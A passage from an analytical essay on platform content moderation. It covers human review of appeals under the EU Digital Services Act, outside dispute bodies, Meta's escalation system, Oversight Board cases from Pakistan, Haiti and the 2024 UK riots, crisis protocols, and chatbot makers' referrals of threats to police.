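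The 2019 Copyright Directive, an older EU law, gives their reading some support. It expressly requires human review when users dispute decisions to block or remove their uploads, so legislators knew how to demand review of individual decisions. The looser reading is harder to reconcile with the word "solely". If a model rejects a complaint today and an expert checks a sample of rejections next month, the original decision still seems to rest on automated means alone.

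The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) includes a January question asking the Commission how it reviews and enforces this ban. Until a court or the Commission settles what supervision means, a platform takes a legal risk if its human reviewers see only a sample of complaints.

The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of their software's accuracy and possible error rate, the number of complaints they received, and how often they reversed a decision. The largest platforms must also report how many people moderate content in each official EU language and what qualifications and training those people have. Outsiders can use these figures to spot languages with very few reviewers. But the software's error rate doesn't show how accurately people decide complaints, and platforms calculate it themselves.

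The UK's rules put human checks at an earlier stage. Ofcom, the regulator, issued a code on illegal content under the Online Safety Act, which took effect in March 2025. Under the code, certain services should compare uploads with known child abuse images and have people check an appropriate proportion of the matches, starting with those most likely to be mistaken. In June 2025, Ofcom consulted on similar checks for software that detects other illegal content. This targeted review doesn't entitle users to have a person decide their complaints.

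### Taking a dispute outside the platform

EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, count nine certified bodies in eight countries. Users pay nothing or a small fee, and platforms cover the costs. Platforms must engage in good faith but don't have to follow the decisions.

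Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The next table covers the cases where it could review the content.

| What the user challenged | Cases reviewed | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of their own post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A post the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of their account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

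The Centre overturned 59% of the decisions it reviewed. These users cared enough to take their disputes to an outside body, so the platforms' ordinary error rates are probably much lower. The results are more useful for finding the kinds of decisions platforms often get wrong. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of 1,433 disputes about reported hate speech that platforms had left up. A platform could start by auditing similar posts that nobody took to a dispute body.

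The Centre decided 7,378 of roughly 10,300 disputes, or 72%, in the user's favour by default, without seeing the content, because the platform hadn't supplied it. Adding these to the other wins would give users a success rate of 88%, but a default decision doesn't show whether the platform was right.

Another body, User Rights, has the same problem. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in only 72.1% of those where it examined the substance. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice, so both employers have an interest in the system's success.

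Users who win their case often see no change. By User Rights' count, TikTok handled content as the body recommended in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and less than 7% at Meta.

Thomas Hughes, who runs Appeals Centre Europe, sees enormous potential in Article 21 of the DSA (Hughes 2026, *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*). Its use is still tiny compared with that of platforms' own complaints systems. The Centre has about one eligible dispute for every 6,600 complaints that EU users make to platforms in an average year. Dispute bodies can expose patterns of error, but they handle too few cases to replace good review inside the platform.

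### Fix the system or hear the complaint?

Griffin and Stallman think that having a person review every contested decision would be impractical and do little good. They consider six reasons for involving people in automated decisions, drawn from work by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, and find two relevant here: making the system more accurate and explaining its decisions to users. They doubt that it serves anyone's dignity to have a badly paid worker in a distant country glance at a post after a complaint.

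Griffin and Stallman also expect a moderator's brief look to correct few mistakes. People tend to defer to software, and giving moderators more cases may only make them approve its decisions faster. Griffin and Stallman would rather have a smaller, better trained and better paid staff examine representative samples of decisions. When the staff found a fault, they would trace its cause and correct the training data or the matching bank.

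In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, published in the Harvard Law Review, douek argues more broadly for regulating systems instead of individual decisions. Speaking to Hendrix about an earlier draft, douek said the most important choices come before anyone reviews a post, including what the platform amplifies, which features it offers and which kind of error it prefers. Giving users more notice and explanation and a human appeal costs money and slows moderation, and douek saw no evidence that it necessarily makes decisions more accurate.

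EU figures suggest that platforms may be able to afford human review of every complaint, which weakens the part of this argument that rests on scale. EU users contest about 82 million decisions a year across all platforms. Reviewing them would take about 690 full-time staff at one minute each, or about 6,900 at ten minutes. TikTok alone had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026. The large platforms could certainly pay for one-minute reviews of every complaint, and probably for ten-minute reviews.

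Guaranteeing human review to everyone whose post is removed isn't necessarily the best use of staff. More people would complain, and reviewers would have less time for faulty bank entries and for violations that nobody reports.

The digital rights group EFF takes the opposite view, recommending that a person promptly decide every appeal and that users be able to supply context. Defenders of a right to reach a person can cite dignity, explanation and accountability.

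The argument from dignity is that people should be able to put their case to someone who can understand it, especially when a company has accused them of something shameful. Griffin and Stallman's objection is strong when the review is a ten-second glance. But bad working conditions are a reason to improve the job, and a reviewer with enough time and training could give a real hearing. However, real hearings take longer, so a platform can offer fewer of them.

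The need to explain a removal is a weaker reason to require a human reviewer than it used to be, because a language model can write a clear account of how a rule applies to a post. But that account may not match the real cause of the removal, particularly if a different model made the first decision. A person can recognise that a rule doesn't fit the case, but this helps the user only if the person has the power to act on it.

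Accountability is the best argument for a right of appeal. A platform decides what to audit, and it may never look for the faults that matter most to users. It may also go years without carrying out audits it was asked for, as the Oversight Board thought Meta had done. An appeal lets someone outside the company point out a mistake. Even douek accepts that individual errors can be a sign of a wider failure.

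Supporters of the systemic approach can reply that individual appeals help only the people who make them. When Meta finally took the Colombian police cartoon out of its matching bank, it also reversed the remaining removals, including those of users who had not appealed.

For ordinary posts, a sensible compromise is to guarantee everyone who complains a new decision, though not always one made by a person. A different system from the one that removed the post would read the complaint. A person would make the decision when the user's explanation could change the outcome or when a mistake would do serious harm. People would also decide a random sample of the remaining complaints, so that the platform could measure how often its automated rejections were wrong. This would probably satisfy Griffin and Stallman's reading of Article 20, but perhaps not the strict reading.

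### Letting users explain

The compromise works only if users can say why they think the decision is wrong. The Oversight Board had often heard from people who lost posts that condemned or mocked hate speech, so it asked Meta to let users explain this in their appeals. In February 2024, eight in ten people who appealed hate speech removals used this option, which gave Meta about 5.6 million explanations that month if each person appealed once.

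The Oversight Board believes letting users choose an explanation when they appeal can improve Meta's decisions, but it doesn't report how many more mistakes Meta corrected as a result. Users have a motive to choose whichever explanation seems most likely to succeed, so the choice proves little by itself, though it can still help prioritize appeals.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 users say they were raising awareness. The platform was wrong in 40% of their cases and 15% of the others, and it has time to review only 2,000. A random selection would contain about 400 mistakes, while the awareness group would contain 800. The advantage would shrink if other users learned to give this answer to get a human review.

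Users who can only pick a reason from a menu also can't explain to a reviewer what a local nickname means. The Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram users in the EU could not explain their appeals or provide evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made Meta's promise to fix this legally binding. Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files.

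Free text takes longer for a person to read, but a language model could pick out the complaints that contain new information. The model might also favour people who write well or know which words to use, so the platform should test how it treats short complaints and those in less common languages.

User Rights' experience suggests that many decisions can change when a platform receives the user's explanation and looks again. User Rights starts each case by sending that explanation to the platform, which can change its decision immediately. Platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases, although the rate was above half at one platform and about 2% at another. These cases can't show whether platforms changed their decisions because of the explanation or would have done so after any second look.

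A warning before publication may make an appeal unnecessary. The Board recommended a related measure after Meta removed a comment in which a supporter of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot". Meta now warns people when its software detects a possible violation in something they are about to post, so they can change it.

More than 100 million posts triggered this warning over 12 weeks in 2023. A user who rewords a post can still take part in the conversation while it is going on, and no reviewer is needed. The Board does not say how many people changed their posts. If the software is wrong, the warning may persuade people to withdraw something the rules allow, and they will have no removal to appeal.

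### When the platform removes the whole account

Losing an account can cost someone their contacts, photographs and income, so bans deserve more protection than post removals. Suppose a wrongful ban does 500 times as much harm as wrongly removing an ordinary post, and wrongly restoring a banned account does 100 times as much. With the same reviewers as before, a 20-minute review of a ban prevents 0.76 units of harm a minute even if only 5% of bans are wrong. A one-minute review of an ordinary post appeal prevents 0.23 units a minute, although a third of the appealed removals are wrong.

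In June 2026, the Oversight Board ruled on a permanent ban for the first time. The case, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face, and a third made a sexual accusation against her. Meta disabled the account in 2025 because of the threats, and also cited the account's many earlier violations. The Board agreed with the ban but had serious concerns about how Meta handles such cases.

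For most violations, Meta can give an account strikes and ban it when they reach a limit. For the worst violations, such as credible threats or child sexual exploitation, it can ban the account after a single post. A user who gets a strike by mistake has a chance to contest it before losing the account, but a user mistakenly banned for a single post gets no warning.

The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission, largely from people who had lost accounts. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board acknowledges that these comments are anecdotal, so they can't show how often bans are wrong.

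The Board concluded that an appeal is ineffective if the platform runs the same information through the same automated process again. It said that banned users should be able to give written reasons and see the company's explanation after losing access. It also wanted platforms to prioritise human review in edge cases, especially when a single violation led to the ban. These are guiding principles for the whole industry. The Board made no formal recommendations to Meta because the case was a pilot.

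The phrase "edge cases" leaves a platform a lot of freedom to decide who gets a person. Members of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who work on platform safety, proposed a firmer rule to the Oversight Board. *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, by Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues, recommends that a person ideally review every permanent ban on an established account run by a human. Platforms could still ban newly created spam accounts in bulk, because one person with a script can open hundreds a second. They could also temporarily restrict a dangerous account during the review.

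Griffin and Stallman take nearly the same position, despite objecting to individual review. They say that someone who would lose all access to a platform should generally be able to appeal to a human representative, with narrow exceptions such as spam and duplicate accounts. They want the representative to talk with the user rather than just glance at the file. People who disagree about appeals over single posts can therefore agree on this guarantee.

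A guarantee for banned users would not have helped the journalist, because an account holder can appeal only after the platform has acted. Meta did not promptly review either threat, and acted only after she complained to employees she knew. The first internal review removed the sexual accusation but missed the threats, which Meta found only on a second. Someone without those contacts would have had no effective way to get help. Platforms should also give people who report credible threats a quick way to reach a person.

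Meta intends to have people make the final decision on appeals against bans, but its promises to the Commission have not resolved the problem of unjustified bans (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*).

Outside review of account suspensions mostly fails too. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but got the relevant content in fewer than 150 of them. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post that had led to the suspension. A right to human review of suspensions would therefore have to require platforms to keep that post and show it to the reviewer.

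## How should a hard case reach someone with the authority to decide it?

A person who reads an appeal may believe that a post should stay up and still have no power to keep it up. The case then needs escalation, which means passing it to people with more expertise, context or authority. A platform that designs an escalation system has to make five choices:

- what triggers it, such as a partner's warning, a post's reach or a disagreement between reviewers
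- who receives the case
- what that person may do that the previous reviewer could not
- how long they may take
- whether the platform leaves the post up, hides it, labels it or slows its spread in the meantime

### Meta's ladder

The Oversight Board described the levels of Meta's system as they stood in 2022. The table shows the path for posts from accounts listed in cross-check. These posts could get up to five reviews before Meta acted.

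| Level | Who reviews the post | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software or an ordinary reviewer | Applies the standard rules |
| 2 | Regional team of employees and contractors | Knows the language and the country |
| 3 | Early Response Team | Can apply rules that need context, make exceptions and act against a listed account |
| 4 | The same team, with subject experts and staff from public policy, communications and legal | Handles extreme edge cases, internal disagreements and serious risks |
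| 5 | Global leadership | Decides cases with the gravest consequences for the company |

Meta now calls the second and third levels the regions team and the escalations team. Posts from everyone else rarely got past the second level, because the specialists looked at them only when they had time.

Government requests took a faster route. They went to specialised teams that could act immediately, even against a listed account.

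### Errors that only someone senior can correct

Most of Meta's reviewers have to apply the rules as written. Only specialists can use the newsworthiness allowance, or the "spirit of the policy" allowance for posts that break the wording of a rule but not its purpose. Some rules also require a specialist to enforce them. For example, Meta prohibits violent threats against police officers, but an ordinary reviewer can't remove a post under that rule because the decision requires context that only specialists may consider.

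In 2022, about one in 10,000 items that Meta had marked for enforcement reached these specialists through cross-check. A low figure isn't a fault in itself, since some items, such as adverts for fake watches, don't need a specialist to assess whether they are newsworthy. But if even one marked item in 1,000 deserved an exception, at least nine in ten of those items would not have received one unless they reached a specialist some other way.

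The Oversight Board's *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* (2024) concerns a video that showed the names and faces of victims. Meta's rules on child sexual exploitation had no exception for reporting or raising awareness, so an ordinary reviewer would have had to remove the video even if they understood it perfectly. Only the newsworthiness allowance could have kept it up. Most of the Board thought Meta should have used the allowance, while a minority thought people could discuss the issues without identifying the victims. Whichever side was right, Meta was far too slow. It took 18 months to reach a final decision, and by then the video had 21.8 million views.

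Extra reviews at the lower levels can't correct a wrongful removal if those reviewers lack the authority to make the exception it needs. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts, 60 because someone misread them and 40 because they needed an exception. Reviewers who correct 80% of the mistakes within their power would restore 48. A second review of the other 52 might restore about ten more, but none of the 40 that needed an exception.

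Meta's specialists on the Early Response Team had no language or regional expertise and relied on translations and background from the regional team. An exception could therefore depend on how well a colleague explained the post to someone who couldn't read it.

There is a reasonable case for letting only senior specialists grant exceptions. Thousands of contractors would disagree about what counts as newsworthy, and some would use the exception to excuse posts they liked. But when specialists keep granting the same exception, the platform can write it into the rule so that every reviewer can apply it. The specialists then have more time for cases that nobody foresaw.

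### A speech about hanging generals

On 16 May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a video of a politician speaking in parliament the day before. The country was in turmoil after the arrest of Imran Khan, a former prime minister. The politician compared Pakistan's crisis to a flood and described an ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to control the Nile. According to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), he said conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged". The outlet repeated the line about hanging in its caption and in text over the video.

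The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) describes how a news outlet's post reached the Board. Between June and September, Meta's software flagged the post 45 times as a possible violation. Ordinary reviewers judged two of those reports, finding no violation in one and deciding in the other that the post broke the rule against inciting violence. Because the outlet's account was in cross-check, the post stayed up and went to policy and subject experts, who cleared it. Meta then referred the case to the Board because it involved a conflict between free expression and safety.

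The Board agreed with the experts. The politician had named no specific targets and had included himself among those who should hang. Experts on the region told the Board that Pakistani politicians often use such language to draw attention to an issue. The outlet was also reporting the speech rather than endorsing it, which Meta's rules allowed.

Unlike the documentary, this post didn't need a special allowance. Meta's internal guidance already allowed threats shared to raise awareness, although the public rules did not yet include this exception. A well-informed ordinary reviewer could have decided the case correctly, as the first reviewer did.

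The case reached the experts because of who had posted it. The Board's account doesn't suggest that the two reviewers' disagreement triggered any further review. If the outlet had not been on Meta's list, the second reviewer's decision would probably have brought the post down, unless the software had ranked it highly enough for another check.

Disagreement between reviewers would be a fairer reason to escalate a post than a place on a list, but a platform couldn't escalate every split decision. Meta was reviewing about two million posts a day in 2021. If two people had judged each one and disagreed 13% of the time, the lower of the two rates found among Reddit moderators, 260,000 posts a day would have gone to specialists. A more practical rule would escalate a split decision only when the post is spreading widely or concerns something like an election. This post had about 20,000 shares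 and a national election was approaching, so it met both conditions.

Repeated flags also make a wrongful removal more likely. Suppose reviewers mistakenly condemn a permitted post 5% of the time. If a different person had independently judged each of the 45 flags, there would have been a 90% chance that at least one reviewer got it wrong. A platform that removes a post whenever a single reviewer finds a violation will eventually remove a controversial post if its software keeps flagging it. Once an expert has cleared a post, the system should record the decision and reopen it only for new information, such as a change in the rules or a threat to someone the post names.

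The process was slow but did little damage, because the post stayed up. The Board announced the case on 9 January 2024, Pakistan voted on 8 February, and the Board ruled on 4 April. If Meta had hidden the video until then, people could not have watched it on the outlet's page during the last weeks of the campaign.

Another case from Pakistan shows that reviewers can agree and still be wrong. The Oversight Board's *New Decision Highlights Lack of Clarity Around Rules on Content* describes a post that accused someone of blasphemy, which can put a person in legal and physical danger there. Users reported the post repeatedly, but several reviewers found no violation, even though Meta's internal guidance covered people accused of blasphemy in Pakistan. Policy experts saw the post only after a system called HERO picked it up, apparently once it had gone viral, and they decided it broke the rules.

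Repeated reports about a named person in a country where the accusation is known to be dangerous would have been a better reason to escalate this kind of case than virality. A post goes viral only after many people have seen it, and a few hostile neighbours may be enough to put someone at risk.

### Nineteen days in Haiti

In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a video of people trying to break into a Haitian police station cell that held a suspected gang member. One person shouted that they were going to break the lock, and another shouted "they're already dead". According to Meta's *Haitian Police Station Video*, one person also mentioned Bwa Kale, a vigilante movement suspected of killing people it accuses of gang membership.

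A trusted partner, one of the civil society groups with a direct channel to Meta, reported the video 11 days after it appeared. According to Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel*, Meta assessed the risk of violence and removed the video eight days later, after it had been up for 19 days.

In December 2023, the Board agreed that the video had broken the rule against inciting violence, but said Meta should have kept it up as newsworthy because so much time had passed. A call to storm a cell is most dangerous while the crowd is gathering, and weeks later the footage is mainly a record of what happened. Anyone who decides an old case therefore has to consider the danger on the day of the decision, and needs the authority to make an exception if the danger has passed.

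Meta's slow response caused only part of the delay. If Meta had taken a day to answer, close to the median for partner reports, the video would still have been up for 12 days. In its account, Meta mentions no earlier alert from its own software. In the Pakistani case, the software raised 45 alerts about a post that threatened nobody.

The Board asked Meta to assess how well it handles partners' reports, and Meta later published these worldwide figures:

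| | April to June 2022 | April to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Items reported | More than 11,800 | More than 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Items sent to the team that writes the rules | More than 40 | More than 600 |

Meta handled four times as many reports and still became slightly faster. The share sent to the rule-writing team also rose, to about one in 80. Outside partners are valuable for raising such cases because a local group can recognise a new kind of threat before anyone has written a rule for it or trained software to find it.

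The figures can't show whether Meta would now act in time on a similar video from Haiti. Nearly one case in five still took more than five days. Meta groups Haiti with the United States and Canada in its regional results, so the average could hide a slow response in one small country. Meta also measures response time only from when a partner's report arrives, which leaves out the 11 days before it heard about the video. The Board had asked for times by country and for Meta's own targets, but its recommendation required Meta to share these only with the Board.

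Partners can't watch everything. Meta had more than 250 of them reporting from more than 90 countries, or fewer than three per country on average. Meta acknowledges that its response times vary with staffing and can lengthen when demand rises, as is likely when violence breaks out.

EU law creates a similar route for "trusted flaggers". Under Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, national regulators choose organisations with relevant expertise, and platforms must give priority to those organisations' reports of illegal content. The law requires decisions "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. It also gives no priority to warnings that a platform has wrongly removed something, so it would not help a newspaper whose story had been taken down.

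Someone with a useful contact can sometimes get around all of this. Human Rights Watch got its video back that way, and the journalist with the bullseye over her face got Meta to act. Informal contacts can help get urgent mistakes corrected, but they favour well-connected people and leave few records for an auditor to examine. Staff who receive such a request should log it in the same system as everyone else's and note how it arrived.

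### What should happen to the post while it waits?

Meta left both the Pakistani speech and the Haitian video up while it decided what to do, which worked well for the speech but badly for the video. The best way to handle a post while a decision is pending depends on how likely it is to break a rule and how much harm each possible mistake would do.

The next table uses invented numbers to compare four treatments for two posts that each have a 50% chance of breaking a rule. One is war footage that may be too graphic, and the other may be a call to attack someone. Footage that breaks the rule does 10 units of harm an hour if left fully visible, and a real call to violence does 40. Hiding either post does 6 units of harm an hour if the post is permitted. Slowing a post halves its audience. A warning screen removes 80% of the harm from banned footage but only 10% of the harm from a real call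 to violence, and it reduces a permitted post's value by a fifth.

| Treatment | War footage: expected harm per hour | Possible call to violence: expected harm per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Slow | 4.0 | 11.5 |
| Add a warning screen | 1.6 | 18.6 |
| Hide | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A warning screen is best for shocking footage because people who need to see it can click through and others can avoid it. It does little about a call to violence, because the people most likely to act on it will also click through.

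Slowing a post's spread always gives a result here between those of leaving it up and hiding it, because harm rises in proportion to views. Slowing works better when harm doesn't rise that way. For example, a video of an abuse might need only a few viewers to reach an investigator, and a rumour might become dangerous only when it reaches a crowd.

How a platform treats a post while it awaits review also affects how quickly someone has to decide. Hiding either post does 3 units of harm if a specialist answers within an hour, but up to 360 if the answer takes five days. In 2022, Meta's specialists often took more than five days to review posts from listed accounts. A platform that can't promise a quick answer should be more reluctant to hide a post that might be valuable to the public, and more willing to put it behind a warning.

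The platform also needs a default for cases that nobody decides by the deadline. For a possible call to violence, the post could stay hidden while the case moves up a level. For war footage, the platform could keep the warning screen and leave the post available. Returning to the software's original decision would cancel the escalation.

### When policy and business staff join the decision

At the fourth level of Meta's escalation process, the company's public policy, communications and legal staff could contribute to the decision. Public policy staff deal with governments and communications staff protect the company's reputation, so both have reasons unrelated to the rules to care about a post.

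When Meta decided whether to involve senior leaders in a case, the factors it considered included legal liability, geopolitical impact and the risk that a government would block its services. A government can therefore make executives more likely to review a post by threatening to block Facebook, while an ordinary person in danger has no comparable leverage.

The politician in the Pakistani video was criticising the military, and Pakistani authorities regularly ask platforms to restrict posts. Meta told the Board that it had restricted access within Pakistan to thousands of items the authorities had reported under local law. An employee who has to maintain good relations with the government could easily see a risk in leaving up a speech about hanging generals. Meta left the speech up, so the case offers no evidence that such pressure changed the result.

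Meta says in its defence that its operations team makes the decisions and only consults the public policy team, to which it doesn't report. It says this separation helps keep review independent of political and economic influence. That is better than letting lobbyists decide, but their advice can still sway a decision, particularly when they know the country and the person deciding doesn't. The partnerships team, which manages business relationships, also helps run the list of accounts that get extra review.

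Excluding policy staff altogether could make decisions worse, because they may know that a phrase has a violent history or that removing a post could expose local employees to arrest. A better arrangement would let them submit facts in writing but not vote, and would keep predictions about a minister's reaction out of the file. Auditors could then check whether outcomes changed more often when policy or business staff had objected. If leaders overrule the specialists to protect the company, they should record that reason rather than present the decision as an interpretation of the rules.

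### When the next step is the police

Chatbot developers face a similar problem with private conversations, except that the last step may be a call to the police. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that when ChatGPT users seemed to be planning to harm others, the company sent their conversations to a small team that could ban accounts. If reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI might tell the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes an extra stage in which staff investigate the most serious cases using structured criteria. The company refers "imminent and credible" risks to the police even if the user hasn't stated a target, a method and a time.

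OpenAI failed to escalate one such case to the police. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's software flagged a user's descriptions of gun violence in June 2025. About a dozen employees reviewed them, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet the standard for doing so and only banned the account. In February 2026, police identified the user as the suspect in a shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Nobody can know whether a warning would have prevented the shooting, since local police had already visited the suspect's home several times. But the software and the reviewers had flagged the danger, so the failure lay in the standard and in who had the authority to apply it.

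Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* reports that OpenAI's investigators wanted to refer far more than the usual 15 to 30 cases a year. The legal team argued for more user privacy, and the company warned of the distress an unexpected police visit can cause. OpenAI has since said that it would refer the Tumbler Ridge user today. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), at least 25 times the earlier rate. ChatGPT will also be able to end chats when a user fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats (CNA, *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*). These measures resemble hiding a post while someone reviews it, though they can't stop a person who already has a weapon.

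Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also has people review flagged conversations. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes a referral in September 2026 that led to a felony charge. Anthropic also told the FBI about a man in South Korea who had threatened to bomb its headquarters. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) reports that police searched his home on 2 December, found no explosives and decided there was no danger. He said he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke. Anthropic was judging a threat against itself, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to review such decisions afterwards, even though the search doesn't prove that the referral was unreasonable. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo points out that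 it has not committed to publishing its referrals by country, and its figure for the third quarter doesn't show how many led to an arrest or a charge.

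## What should a crisis centre do, and when should it open?

Escalation works only while specialists have time to read the cases they receive. In a war or a riot, thousands of hard cases can arrive within hours, many about events that nobody at the platform understands yet. Some platforms respond by opening a crisis centre, a standing or quickly assembled team that runs moderation during the emergency. The team can move reviewers between queues, explain new slogans and rumours to them, and change what the software does.

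### Why ordinary review breaks down

Suppose the reviewers for one language can handle 1,000 posts a day and normally receive 900. If a riot raises that to 3,000 a day for five days, they end up with 10,000 posts waiting. When volume returns to normal, they can review only 100 extra posts a day, so they need 100 days to catch up, and by then most of the decisions no longer matter. Borrowing staff who can review another 2,000 posts a day would prevent the backlog, but only if the extra staff start at once.

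They also have to know the language and the country, and such people are hard to find at short notice. Some of the platform's existing reviewers may be living through the emergency themselves.

In a crisis, moderation software has to classify material unlike anything in its training data. During riots in the UK in 2024, people used the hashtag EnoughIsEnough to organise gatherings that turned violent. The same words could be an ordinary complaint about immigration policy, and a model trained before the riots would not have learned to treat them as a warning.

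Missed threats and wrongful removals both do more harm in a crisis. People may act on a call to burn down a hotel housing asylum seekers that same evening if software misses it, and they may drive down a road under fire if software has removed the warning about it. Lowering the threshold for removal, as Meta did in October 2023, makes wrongful removals more likely.

### How Meta built its crisis tools

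Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021, after his supporters attacked the US Capitol. In May, the Oversight Board ruled that Facebook had been right to suspend him but that none of its rules allowed an indefinite suspension. The Board told the company to write and publish a policy for crises that its normal processes could not handle, with a fixed time for reviewing any emergency decision.

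In a second case, a dedicated team removed a post that two Amharic-speaking reviewers had left up. The post appeared in November 2021, during Ethiopia's civil war, on a page run by the Tigray regional government, and it urged soldiers to turn their guns on the prime minister's side. Staff at a temporary operations centre that Meta was running for the war reviewed the post again and removed it two days after it went up. In 2022 the Board asked Meta to consider a lasting mechanism with the expertise and capacity to work throughout a conflict. Meta later created a crisis coordination team to oversee its operations during emergencies.

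Meta announced its Crisis Policy Protocol in August 2022, after consulting more than 50 outside experts. Meta's *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2023) describes a framework for choosing policy and product measures when the risk of imminent harm rises, but doesn't give the conditions for activating it or name who decides. Meta has declined to publish the protocol as a separate policy, saying the protocol guides the use of other rules rather than telling users what they may post.

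The protocol is one of several tools, which Meta can use separately or together.

| Tool | What it does | Use in the 2024 UK riots |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis Policy Protocol | Offers a set of emergency measures to choose from | Activated in August |
| Temporary high-risk location | Adds bans for a named place, such as on calls to bring weapons, and allows closer monitoring | 6 to 20 August |
| Integrity Product Operations Center | Brings experts from across the company together to respond in real time | Not opened |
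| Crisis Assessment Framework | Helps operations staff decide whether teams or systems need more support | Meta launched an updated version that summer |

Meta (2024) says it can declare a high-risk location without activating the protocol, though both decisions use some of the same warning signs. A critical event team in Meta's operations division applies the assessment framework. According to Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), the team's conclusion nearly always matches the decision on the protocol.

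### Eight days in Britain

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls and injured ten other people at a children's dance workshop in Southport, in north-west England. Police arrested him immediately. Social media users circulated a false name for him and claimed he was a Muslim asylum seeker who had recently arrived by boat. Police disputed the rumours at noon the next day. Later that day, a crowd attacked a mosque with bricks and petrol bombs. Protests against Muslims and immigrants spread to 28 cities and towns, and many became riots.

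The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) examines three Facebook posts from that period:

- On 31 July, a user called for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where "migrants" and "scum" lived.
- The same day, another user shared an image, probably made with AI, of four Muslim men chasing a crying toddler past the Houses of Parliament. One held a knife, and a plane was flying towards Big Ben.
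- On 4 August, a third user shared an image of a giant white man chasing smaller Muslim men. It gave a time and place for a protest in Newcastle on 10 August.

Users reported all three posts. Meta's software marked them as within the rules, then rejected the users' appeals. Nobody at Meta looked at the posts until the Board selected the cases months later.

Meta activated the protocol in August and declared the whole UK a high-risk location on the 6th, eight days after the stabbings and one day before the riots ended. By then, all three posts were already up. The Board thought Meta should have acted in the first hours and days, when false information about the attacker was spreading fastest.

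Activating the protocol sooner might not have changed any of the three decisions. The first post broke Meta's ordinary rules, which already covered calls to burn down a building, so human review was more necessary than an emergency rule. Meta removed the post as soon as a person reviewed it.

The images are more troubling, because Meta's own experts still thought they were permitted. The experts took the four men in one image to represent whoever had been falsely accused of the Southport attack, not Muslims in general. They found no threat or target in the Newcastle image, and they wanted to protect announcements of protests. The Board overturned both decisions. Its reading is more convincing, since the Southport attacker acted alone and had no connection with London or planes. The Newcastle image also invited people to gather after several days in which similar gatherings had ended in attacks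 on Muslims and immigrants.

None of the three posts had gone viral. One had fewer than 1,000 views, and the Board says the other two had more than 1,000, so a queue that ranks posts by how fast they spread would probably have put them near the bottom.

Meta did better with the false name. Fact-checkers labelled several posts that contained it, and Meta reduced their visibility within hours. X relied on notes written by its users. The Board cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate on five prominent X accounts that spread false information during the riots. Only one of their 1,060 posts had a note, although some may not have needed one.

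The Board asked Meta to choose core criteria that would activate the protocol immediately. Meta's list contained only conditions that might lead to activation, which left staff to argue about each crisis as it unfolded. The Board also wanted in-house reviewers to see posts that could lead to imminent violence and to send ordinary reviewers time-limited guidance.

Meta considered the first request for several months and declined it in March 2026, saying that its framework balances speed and consistency with the flexibility to adapt. Flexibility is useful once a crisis has begun, but it does not explain why Meta shouldn't at least put a team to work when a mosque is attacked amid a false rumour. Meta's operations staff weigh signals such as a rise in user reports, detection tools that can't keep up, and gaps in enforcement, all of which appear when moderation is already struggling.

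Meta accepted part of the second request. It has written instructions for ordinary reviewers to escalate certain posts during a crisis, including images that could lead to violence. These instructions would not have helped in the UK cases unless the software had also sent the posts to a reviewer.

### Two videos nobody checked

In March 2025, the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte was arrested and taken to the Netherlands to face charges of crimes against humanity at the International Criminal Court. Days later, a Facebook user reshared a video of a protest in Serbia. Someone had added chants of "Duterte" and a patriotic Filipino song, so that it looked like a rally for him in the Netherlands. The original post had about 100,000 views.

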